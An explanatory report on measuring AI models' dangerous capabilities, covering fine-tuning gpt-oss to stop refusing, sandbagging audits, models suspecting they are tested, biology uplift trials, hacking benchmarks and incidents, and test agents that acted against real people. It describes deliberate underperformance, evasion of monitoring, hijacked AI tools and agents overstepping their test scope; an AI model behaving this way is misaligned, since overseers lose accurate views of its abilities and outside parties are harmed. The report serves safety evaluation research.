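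*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The company imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of extra training on it.

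The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then made two specialised versions. One practised biology questions while searching the web, with extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where the model was furthest behind human experts. The other practised on 264 hacking competition puzzles. They kept the hardest puzzles for the final test and used another set to decide when to stop training.

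| Compared with | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | Much better on several tests | Slightly better on the hardest puzzles, but within the margin of error |
| o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Other companies' open-weight models | Generally better, sometimes by very little | Not compared |

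The extra training mattered on one biology test, a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the approximate human expert score of 20%.

Training helped much less with hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and from web searches, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and searching rarely helped it solve them. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early or managing its time badly. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several actions at each step. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Because the methods differ, their limited results together are better evidence of a limit than the failure of any one of them would be.

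OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the specially trained versions of gpt-oss did not reach the level of danger the company calls "High", which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Much of the support for this conclusion came from the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. OpenAI had removed o3's refusals for the biology tests but had not given it the same specialised training. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it could have underestimated gpt-oss too.

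The comparison with other open-weight models has a different bias. The researchers did not give those models extra training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. This made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. When another model beat gpt-oss anyway, the researchers could be more confident that the other model was better.

Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's limit because they had fairly little training data, used simple scaffolds, and did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also testing its own product before a release it wanted to make, and outsiders can't repeat the work without its private training software. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with the company. The study is still much stronger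 evidence than refusal rates, which developers had often relied on for earlier open-weight releases.

### How hard should evaluators try?

AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. Evaluators risk missing a real danger if they try much less hard than the likely attacker would, and risk a false alarm if they try much harder. A model that becomes dangerous only after experts spend a million dollars training it further may be a serious concern if the attacker is a government, but it gives little help to a novice with a chatbot subscription. A single score can't describe both cases, so evaluators could report one score for a plain prompt, another for a skilled user with tools, and a third for a team that can train the model.

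Counting hours gives only a rough comparison between testers' effort and users' effort. Suppose four testers spend 160 hours each on a model, or 640 hours in all. If 10,000 users each spend an hour trying to misuse it, they put in more than 15 times as many hours. The users' advantage is smaller than this suggests because most of them will repeat one another's failures, but only one of them has to find a method that works and post it online.

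Sharing is a greater problem with open-weight models. A skilled group can pay for the training once and publish the modified model, which a novice can then download for free. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a novice will have only the version a novice could produce.

The developer of a closed model can also act on problems found after release. Redwood recommends running the tests again whenever elicitation methods improve, which works as long as nobody steals the model. If the new tests reveal more dangerous capabilities, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it, and Redwood doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole AI research community. Tests of an open-weight model before release therefore have to allow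 for elicitation methods nobody has invented yet.

Testers also need to check whether some protections survive further training. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous material. AISI found that the filtering was effective but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). A low score from a filtered model therefore isn't enough to show that the model would stay harmless if an attacker fine-tuned it.

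A smaller allowance could be justified because attackers will probably switch to better open-weight models as these appear, so what people could do with an old model in five years may hardly matter. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. But Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available. A series of releases could each add a little and together make highly dangerous abilities available to everyone.

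### Sandbagging and suspicion of tests

Extra prompts, tools and computing time may not help if the model is deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some of a set of five models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team was right about only one of the five models. When it could also train the models, it was right about two, which is still worse than guessing.

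Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score either way.

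The exercise involved few models and one team of auditors. People had trained the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperformed for its own reasons might be harder to correct. According to the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's findings, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had seen no evidence of models underperforming spontaneously by December 2025, though some could do so when told to.

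Evaluators can have another AI model monitor a model's reasoning and actions, but several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic has looked for such suspicion inside its models as well as in what they write. In 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, its reviewers found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that gives these figures, criticises Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

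A model that suspects it is being tested may still do its best, and the audit examined behaviour rather than ability. But evaluators can't rule out suspicion just because the model never mentions it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about models with unintended aims by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also acknowledges, as a limitation, that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

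### What should a report disclose?

Some developers share details of their tests privately with government institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Three of its 28 criteria concern elicitation. A report should identify the exact version of the model, state which safety measures were active and how the testers adapted to them, and describe the elicitation techniques in adequate detail. For gpt-oss, a reader would then know whether a score of zero came from the version that refused or the one that didn't.

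Under the standard, developers should also say in advance what result would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent. They should report the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score and the results under other test conditions, as well as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. If a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, which can then confirm in the public report that it has seen the detail.

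VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist for academic papers that test an existing model on a practical task. Gringras and Salahshoor proposed it after finding that many papers omitted basic settings. It builds on the details they had looked for, such as the model version, whether reasoning was on, and which prompts, tools and scaffolding were used. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. They also want funders to help pay for access to models, since a researcher who can afford only an old model can disclose everything and still learn little about the newest one.

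Neither standard measures how good the test was. McCaslin and colleagues say theirs covers only the quality of the reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor can check what a paper states, but not whether an undisclosed setting would have changed the result. A report can list 20 techniques without showing that the team used them well, and it can't include the results of a technique that nobody tried.

A second team can test the claim more directly by trying to beat the published score on new tasks, using the resources an attacker would be expected to have. METR did something close to this when it retested the same models on the kernel benchmark with more elicitation. Readers of a complete report on the original test would have known that the scaffolding was minimal, but not how much better the models could do.

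## Do high scores on biology tests mean that a model helps people do harm?

In early 2025 AI models began to outscore biologists on written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Such a score is good evidence of a model's knowledge. But a person who wanted to start an outbreak would still have to get the right advice out of the model, turn it into a workable plan, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

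Researchers have run trials on several of these steps. Models often help people a lot with written tasks. The largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, but it was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit.

### What the written tests measure

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025. It asks about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the test is a proxy task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, of which 172 need images. On the other 107, human experts scored 21.1%. A model that scored 40% on those would nearly double the experts' score but still get most of the questions wrong.

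Other tests show models much further ahead of experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used its own open-ended questions about common laboratory problems. PhD-level experts scored 44%, and the best models scored a little over 80%.

Experts write the test questions in technical terms, but a novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which details to mention and may not recognise a wrong answer, much like the users in the Oxford medical trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one reason the novices in its laboratory trial got less help than the test scores implied.

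Developers used to cite models' poor scores on biology tests as a reason to think the models were safe. METR notes that they can no longer do this, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. Losing that reason doesn't show that the models are dangerous.

Many experts treat a high score as a warning. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of those surveyed did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had already done it. The fivefold increase is the specialists' judgement of how much such abilities would matter in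 practice, made before anyone had published a large laboratory trial.

### Planning exercises

In the first controlled studies, people wrote plans with or without a model. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had teams play attackers. The main comparison was between eight teams that had the internet and a model and four that had only the internet. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Experts then scored how workable the plans were.

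The scores with and without a model were not significantly different. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big 64% of the time. But a comparison of eight teams with four can reliably detect only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, the average team with a model would have to outscore about 97% of teams without one for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a difference. The models also dated from the summer of 2023 and often refused to help, so the study partly measured their refusals.

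OpenAI ran a larger study, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet with or without GPT-4. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer refusals. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. If each group of 50 was split evenly, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average person with GPT-4 would outscore about 79% of those without it. It could easily have missed a smaller but useful gain.

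Later studies with better models found larger effects. Gupta and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 planning trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios don't show how good the plans were, because an increase from 4 to 10 points out of 100 gives about the same ratio as one from 30 to 76. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

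AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those without (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can make a difference sound larger than probabilities do. If 10% of people succeed without a model, 4.7 times the odds means that 34% succeed with one, which is 3.4 times as many. If 50% succeed without a model, 82% succeed with one.

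*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest gains on written tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that the experts attempted. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts the novices' overall accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most of the problems wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

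Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues describe, is harder to reconcile with these gains. In it, 527 people with little training planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 140 of them worked on biology. Some used only the internet, some used a model Amazon had not yet released, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The experts who marked the plans did not know who had used the model. In biology they rated the model's instructions as expert level or better in 19% of cases, but Amazon found no "material uplift".

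That finding does not rule out real help from the model. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons, was at least one point on the 0-to-10 scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. The same method, with groups of similar size, did find material uplift for radiological weapons, so it could detect a large effect. Amazon added safeguards in that area and tested the model again before wider release.

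Experts can only estimate whether these plans would work. They can spot a missing step, but they can't tell whether the person who wrote the plan has steady hands, would notice contamination or could get the supplies.

How much better instructions help depends on where people would otherwise fail. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of having workable instructions from 10% to 40%, and the novice has a 5% chance of carrying them out either way. The novice's overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 2%. But if novices could already find workable instructions online 90% of the time, even a model that always provided them would raise the overall chance of success only from 4.5% to 5%.

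### Novices in the laboratory

The first laboratory trials were too small to give a reliable estimate of uplift, though trials of that size can reveal problems with a study's design. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people, and Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one with ten of its employees.

The company Active Site then ran a much larger trial, which Hong and colleagues report. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Both groups had to find their own instructions for the tasks and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

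The tasks used a harmless stand-in to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped with some of the steps. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, they found that for 21 of the steps, more people had completed the step with models than without. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.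 They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues think that watching a demonstration may teach some skills, such as keeping cells sterile or judging whether they are healthy, better than reading text does. Over the weeks, people who had the models came to think them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

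### Why the trial's result is weak evidence of safety

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that models don't help, or that the trial was too small to show that they do. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer people did, which made any difference much harder to detect.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to 12.3%. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, or about four times as many as took part.

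The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made people much less successful or more than twice as successful. A fivefold improvement would fit the data badly.

The models also went out of date quickly. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 only partway through.

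Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at how much the older models' mistakes mattered. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and used those in the laboratory. The table shows how many people got each stage right in their last attempt.

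| Stage of the DNA task | People with models who reached it |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the correct products | 12 |

The success rate for the hands-on work was only 21% if 56 people were really ready for it, but 41% if 29 were. The hands-on step was therefore less of an obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice from the models was probably a bigger obstacle than it seemed. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, though, so we can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with the right pieces.

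Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials with such models could find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it would take another trial to find out whether better advice on a computer helps more people succeed in a laboratory.

The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might help a model to diagnose a problem. METR notes in its essay that people may need longer to learn how to use a model, and that other companies may take months to build useful tools around it. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. In AISI's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the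 model were more likely to succeed, but AISI has not published the details. Neither finding settles whether more use helps, because people chose how much to use the models, and someone whose experiment is going well may have more to ask about.

Participants also had only 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about four weeks of full-time work. They were not supposed to study between sessions. A determined attacker could spend years and get help from other people.

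In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a stock of materials, and the researchers simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. Someone who had to buy equipment and supplies without attracting attention would probably fail more often. The trial didn't test whether a model would help with that.

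### Is the danger overstated?

People who think the danger has been overstated can point out that predictions based on test scores turned out too high. In a survey before the results were known, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 73 failed, even with a laboratory provided and the safety filters off. According to METR's essay, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

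Brent and McKelvey (2025), by contrast, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their evidence consists of examples of models' answers, which can show how good the guidance is but not whether people can follow it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) answer that objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that critics treat tacit knowledge, or know-how that people find hard to write down, as one barrier when it covers several very different skills. People can learn basic techniques in days with a teacher, or in weeks without one. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but they say the simplest routes to misuse don't require it.

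The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, more than the researchers had expected. But only 6.6% of that group completed all three core tasks, so learning the separate skills is much easier than completing the whole sequence. A longer trial would show how much of the difference comes from lack of time.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. A trained biologist starts with many of the skills that novices lack and can spot more of a model's mistakes. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the markers judged none of the plans fully viable. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research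 in the wet lab* (2025) describes ordinary research in which GPT-5 devised changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. That is strong evidence that a model can improve real laboratory work, but it doesn't measure uplift.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that experts in the relevant field are likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting from a model, rather than wholly new abilities. But it adds that experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, models may increase the number of people who could do harm, even if they do little for complete beginners.

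Automation could eventually make hands-on skill less important. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner discusses AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments from requests in ordinary language and run the equipment. Skilled people still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The study did not test whether a novice could use it to do dangerous work.

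Both sides could learn a lot from another laboratory trial with current models. METR's essay suggests running one about every six months, separately from the quicker tests that developers do before each release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions. Finding the staff was harder, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. The essay therefore urges developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

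A clear positive result would raise experts' estimates of the risk of an outbreak, though perhaps by less than the size of the measured effect suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

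## Do hacking tests overstate or understate the threat?

Hacking tests are easier to check against real events than biology tests, which nobody can safely check against a real outbreak. People attack computer systems every day, and security companies record many of the attempts. In October 2026, those records provided evidence that hacking tests can both overstate and understate the threat. AI had helped researchers turn old, neglected bugs in some of the web's most common software into working attacks, but the wave of break-ins that many experts expected did not follow.

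### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

Evaluators use three main kinds of hacking test, and each leaves out part of a real attack.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Break into a small program or website and find a hidden piece of text | Choosing a target, and searching through a lot of sound code for one weak spot |
| Simulated network, or cyber range | Work through many steps on connected machines to reach protected data | Staff who fight back, the clutter of a working company, and any penalty for getting noticed |
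| Search for unknown flaws | Find a flaw in real software that nobody has reported | Whether an attack that uses the flaw would work on servers with different settings and other defences |

The designer of a hacking puzzle has planted a flaw, so the model can keep looking until it finds it. With most real software, an attacker has no such assurance and has to decide which leads to follow and when to give up. A model that reports flaws that don't exist also wastes the time of whoever checks them.

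A simulated network is closer to a real break-in because the model has to link many steps together. But unless the designers add defenders, the model can set off alerts without being stopped. Suppose a model completes a 20-step attack on a simulated network 60% of the time. In a real company, each step might have a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. The model would get through all 20 steps unnoticed only about 36% of the time, so its success rate would fall from 60% to about 22%.

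Testers don't need to plant an answer when an AI model searches real software for flaws, and they can often confirm a flaw by running the program. A model that scores low on such a search can still find flaws that matter. NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* describes CyberGym, a 2025 test in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran AI models on 188 open-source projects. The models found only around 2% of the flaws, but they discovered 17 new bugs, including 15 zero-days, which attackers can use before any fix exists.

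### What it means to outgrow a test

By mid-2026 the public hacking puzzles were too easy for the best models. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished by their scores. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and he called the free tests useless. Armadin has a commercial reason to say this because it sells attack testing, but Stanford's warning is consistent with his view.

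Two models with the same perfect score can differ greatly in what they could do in a long attack. Suppose a weaker model solves 98% of a certain kind of puzzle and a stronger one solves 99.8%. On a test of 40 such puzzles, the weaker model gets full marks 45% of the time and the stronger one 92%, so they could easily tie. If a real attack took 100 steps of the same difficulty, with no retries, the weaker model would complete it 13% of the time and the stronger one 82%. (Both calculations assume that successes are independent.)

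As with the biology tests, high scores on short puzzles take away one reason to think the models are safe, but they don't prove that the models are dangerous. Evaluators need longer and harder tasks. AISI's time horizon is one way to keep measuring progress after the short tasks stop being useful. With a large computing budget, it had reached about 14 hours for the best models.

Comparisons between models also remain useful. In May 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding security flaws. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, points out that GPT-5.5 was generally available and links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more scaffolding. A test of that model with a plain prompt would probably have underestimated its ability.

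### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, its first outside security audit in several years found a bug that its developers then left in place. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the PHP Foundation's explanation that the possible fixes risked breaking other software, that the few people who understood the code well were busy, and that nobody knew how an attacker could use the bug to run programs on someone else's server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

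In August 2026 an outside review by AI companies drew serious attention to this bug and a second one. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, says that a team called Calif had used AI to develop working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. In 2024 the bug had seemed less urgent to the developers than it was, because nobody had yet found an attack. They made much the same error as an evaluator who treats a failed test as an upper bound on what an AI can do.

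The PHP Foundation arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the fixes first and released them publicly on 21 October. By then the two flaws were called PHP2Shell, and companies and governments were taking hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but Amazon recorded attempts to exploit them from 17 October, four days before the public fix. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

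Many security experts, including Whittaker, expected mass break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) On 23 October dozens of experts gave a similar account to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, saying that most publicly available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

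Two security companies withdrew claims that went further than their evidence. Sophos reported a successful attack, then retracted the report and said it had seen only a small number of failed attempts. Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, said on 23 October that an attack on a European government agency was related to PHP2Shell. It retracted the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. Both claims concerned attacks on flaws that AI had helped to expose. Even if true, they would not have been evidence that the attackers themselves used AI.

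As of 26 October, no mass exploitation had been reported, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Thirty-five attacks had succeeded in taking control of decoy servers that a researcher, Adel Karimi, had set up to record attacks. Karimi had deliberately chosen settings that made the attack easier, so the successes proved that the danger was real but didn't show how often an attack would work elsewhere. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs distinguished between a large number of attempts, an exploit that works on one particular server, and a mass attack that succeeds on servers with many different settings, and only the last would have matched the early fears.

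The poor results of the public exploits also understated what experts could do. The security company Trail of Bits had an unpublished exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked on ordinary servers under normal load. The difference between what most attackers had managed in a few days and what a skilled team could do with the same flaws is a kind of elicitation gap.

On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and breached a network linked to the US government. This was serious for the victims but far from the mass attack people had feared. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

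The small number of known break-ins can't settle that question, because the response probably prevented some. Whittaker credits the early fixes for big hosts, as well as luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. If the hosts had ignored the warning and the damage had still been small, the case that experts had exaggerated the danger would be much stronger. Many servers were also still unpatched at the end of October, and some victims may not have noticed or reported an attack.

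In another real case, the security company Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to build a complete exploit for two flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. WordPress fixed the flaws in July 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* rates the worse one 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Searchlight was doing research, but criminals seem to have used AI in a similar way. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* reported that Google had linked a criminal group's exploit to AI from the way it was written. The exploit required a valid username and password, and Google helped get the flaw disclosed before the group could carry out a planned mass attack.

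### When one success is enough

Because retries are cheap in hacking, even a low success rate can be dangerous. A model can search one program after another for flaws, and running a suspected exploit on a private copy of the software shows whether it works. AISI puts the cost of a long run at about $10, so a model that finds a usable flaw in 1% of runs would find one for about every $1,000 spent, on average. Yet an evaluator who ran it 20 times would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

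One hacking success can spread, because whoever finds a working exploit can copy it, sell it or use it on every server with the same weakness. A novice who manages to grow cells in a laboratory can't copy that success in the same way.

By the morning of 26 October, decoy systems run by a Dutch laboratory had received more than 50,000 PHP2Shell requests from over 600 addresses, or roughly 80 per address. But an exploit that doesn't work with a server's settings will probably keep failing however many times it is sent. To estimate the danger, evaluators would have to measure the chance of finding at least one working exploit on a realistic budget, and then test that exploit on many ordinary servers.

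Defenders can also run the search many times and start before the software is released. But they have to repair what they find. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation says it now receives more bug reports but has about as many contributors as before. If models find flaws faster than people can fix them, the danger may grow even when defenders have the better models.

### Two disputed break-ins

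In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's scheme to reward outsiders who find flaws in its security. The agents got in through another company's business software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

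凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Washington Post, describes a claim by the AI startup Cathedral that it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Cathedral saw salary details, meeting records and staff messages about advanced models. It argued that ordinary weaknesses in business software were enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that Cathedral had not reached its models' weights or customers' conversations with them, and had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

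Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the other company's. If so, "under 12 hours" is accurate for the route that worked but leaves out the days spent on failed attempts. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. A test on a simulated network without defenders would not have shown this detection and response.

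Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the scheme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since Cathedral sells defences against such attacks and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought that the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

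The break-in is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had a real weakness, but weaker evidence of uplift, because no equally skilled team tried the same target without the agents.

The dispute over Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is about whether AI helped the attackers at all. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from it in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the attackers had prepared for months, including by holding fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the theft. Segal thinks the other steps needed no AI.

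If Segal is right, the theft is evidence that attackers can take over an AI tool that a company has given access to its systems, not that models have made attackers more skilled. A test of how well a model can hack would not measure the risk of such a takeover. Evaluators would have to test whether outsiders can misdirect the tool and how much damage it could do with its access.

### When a realistic test reaches real people

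Evaluators could make hacking tests more accurate by giving models everything that a real attacker has, including the internet, but this can be dangerous, as AISI found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Such settings were common in tests of advanced models.

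On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI counted 19 actions that agents had taken against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs.

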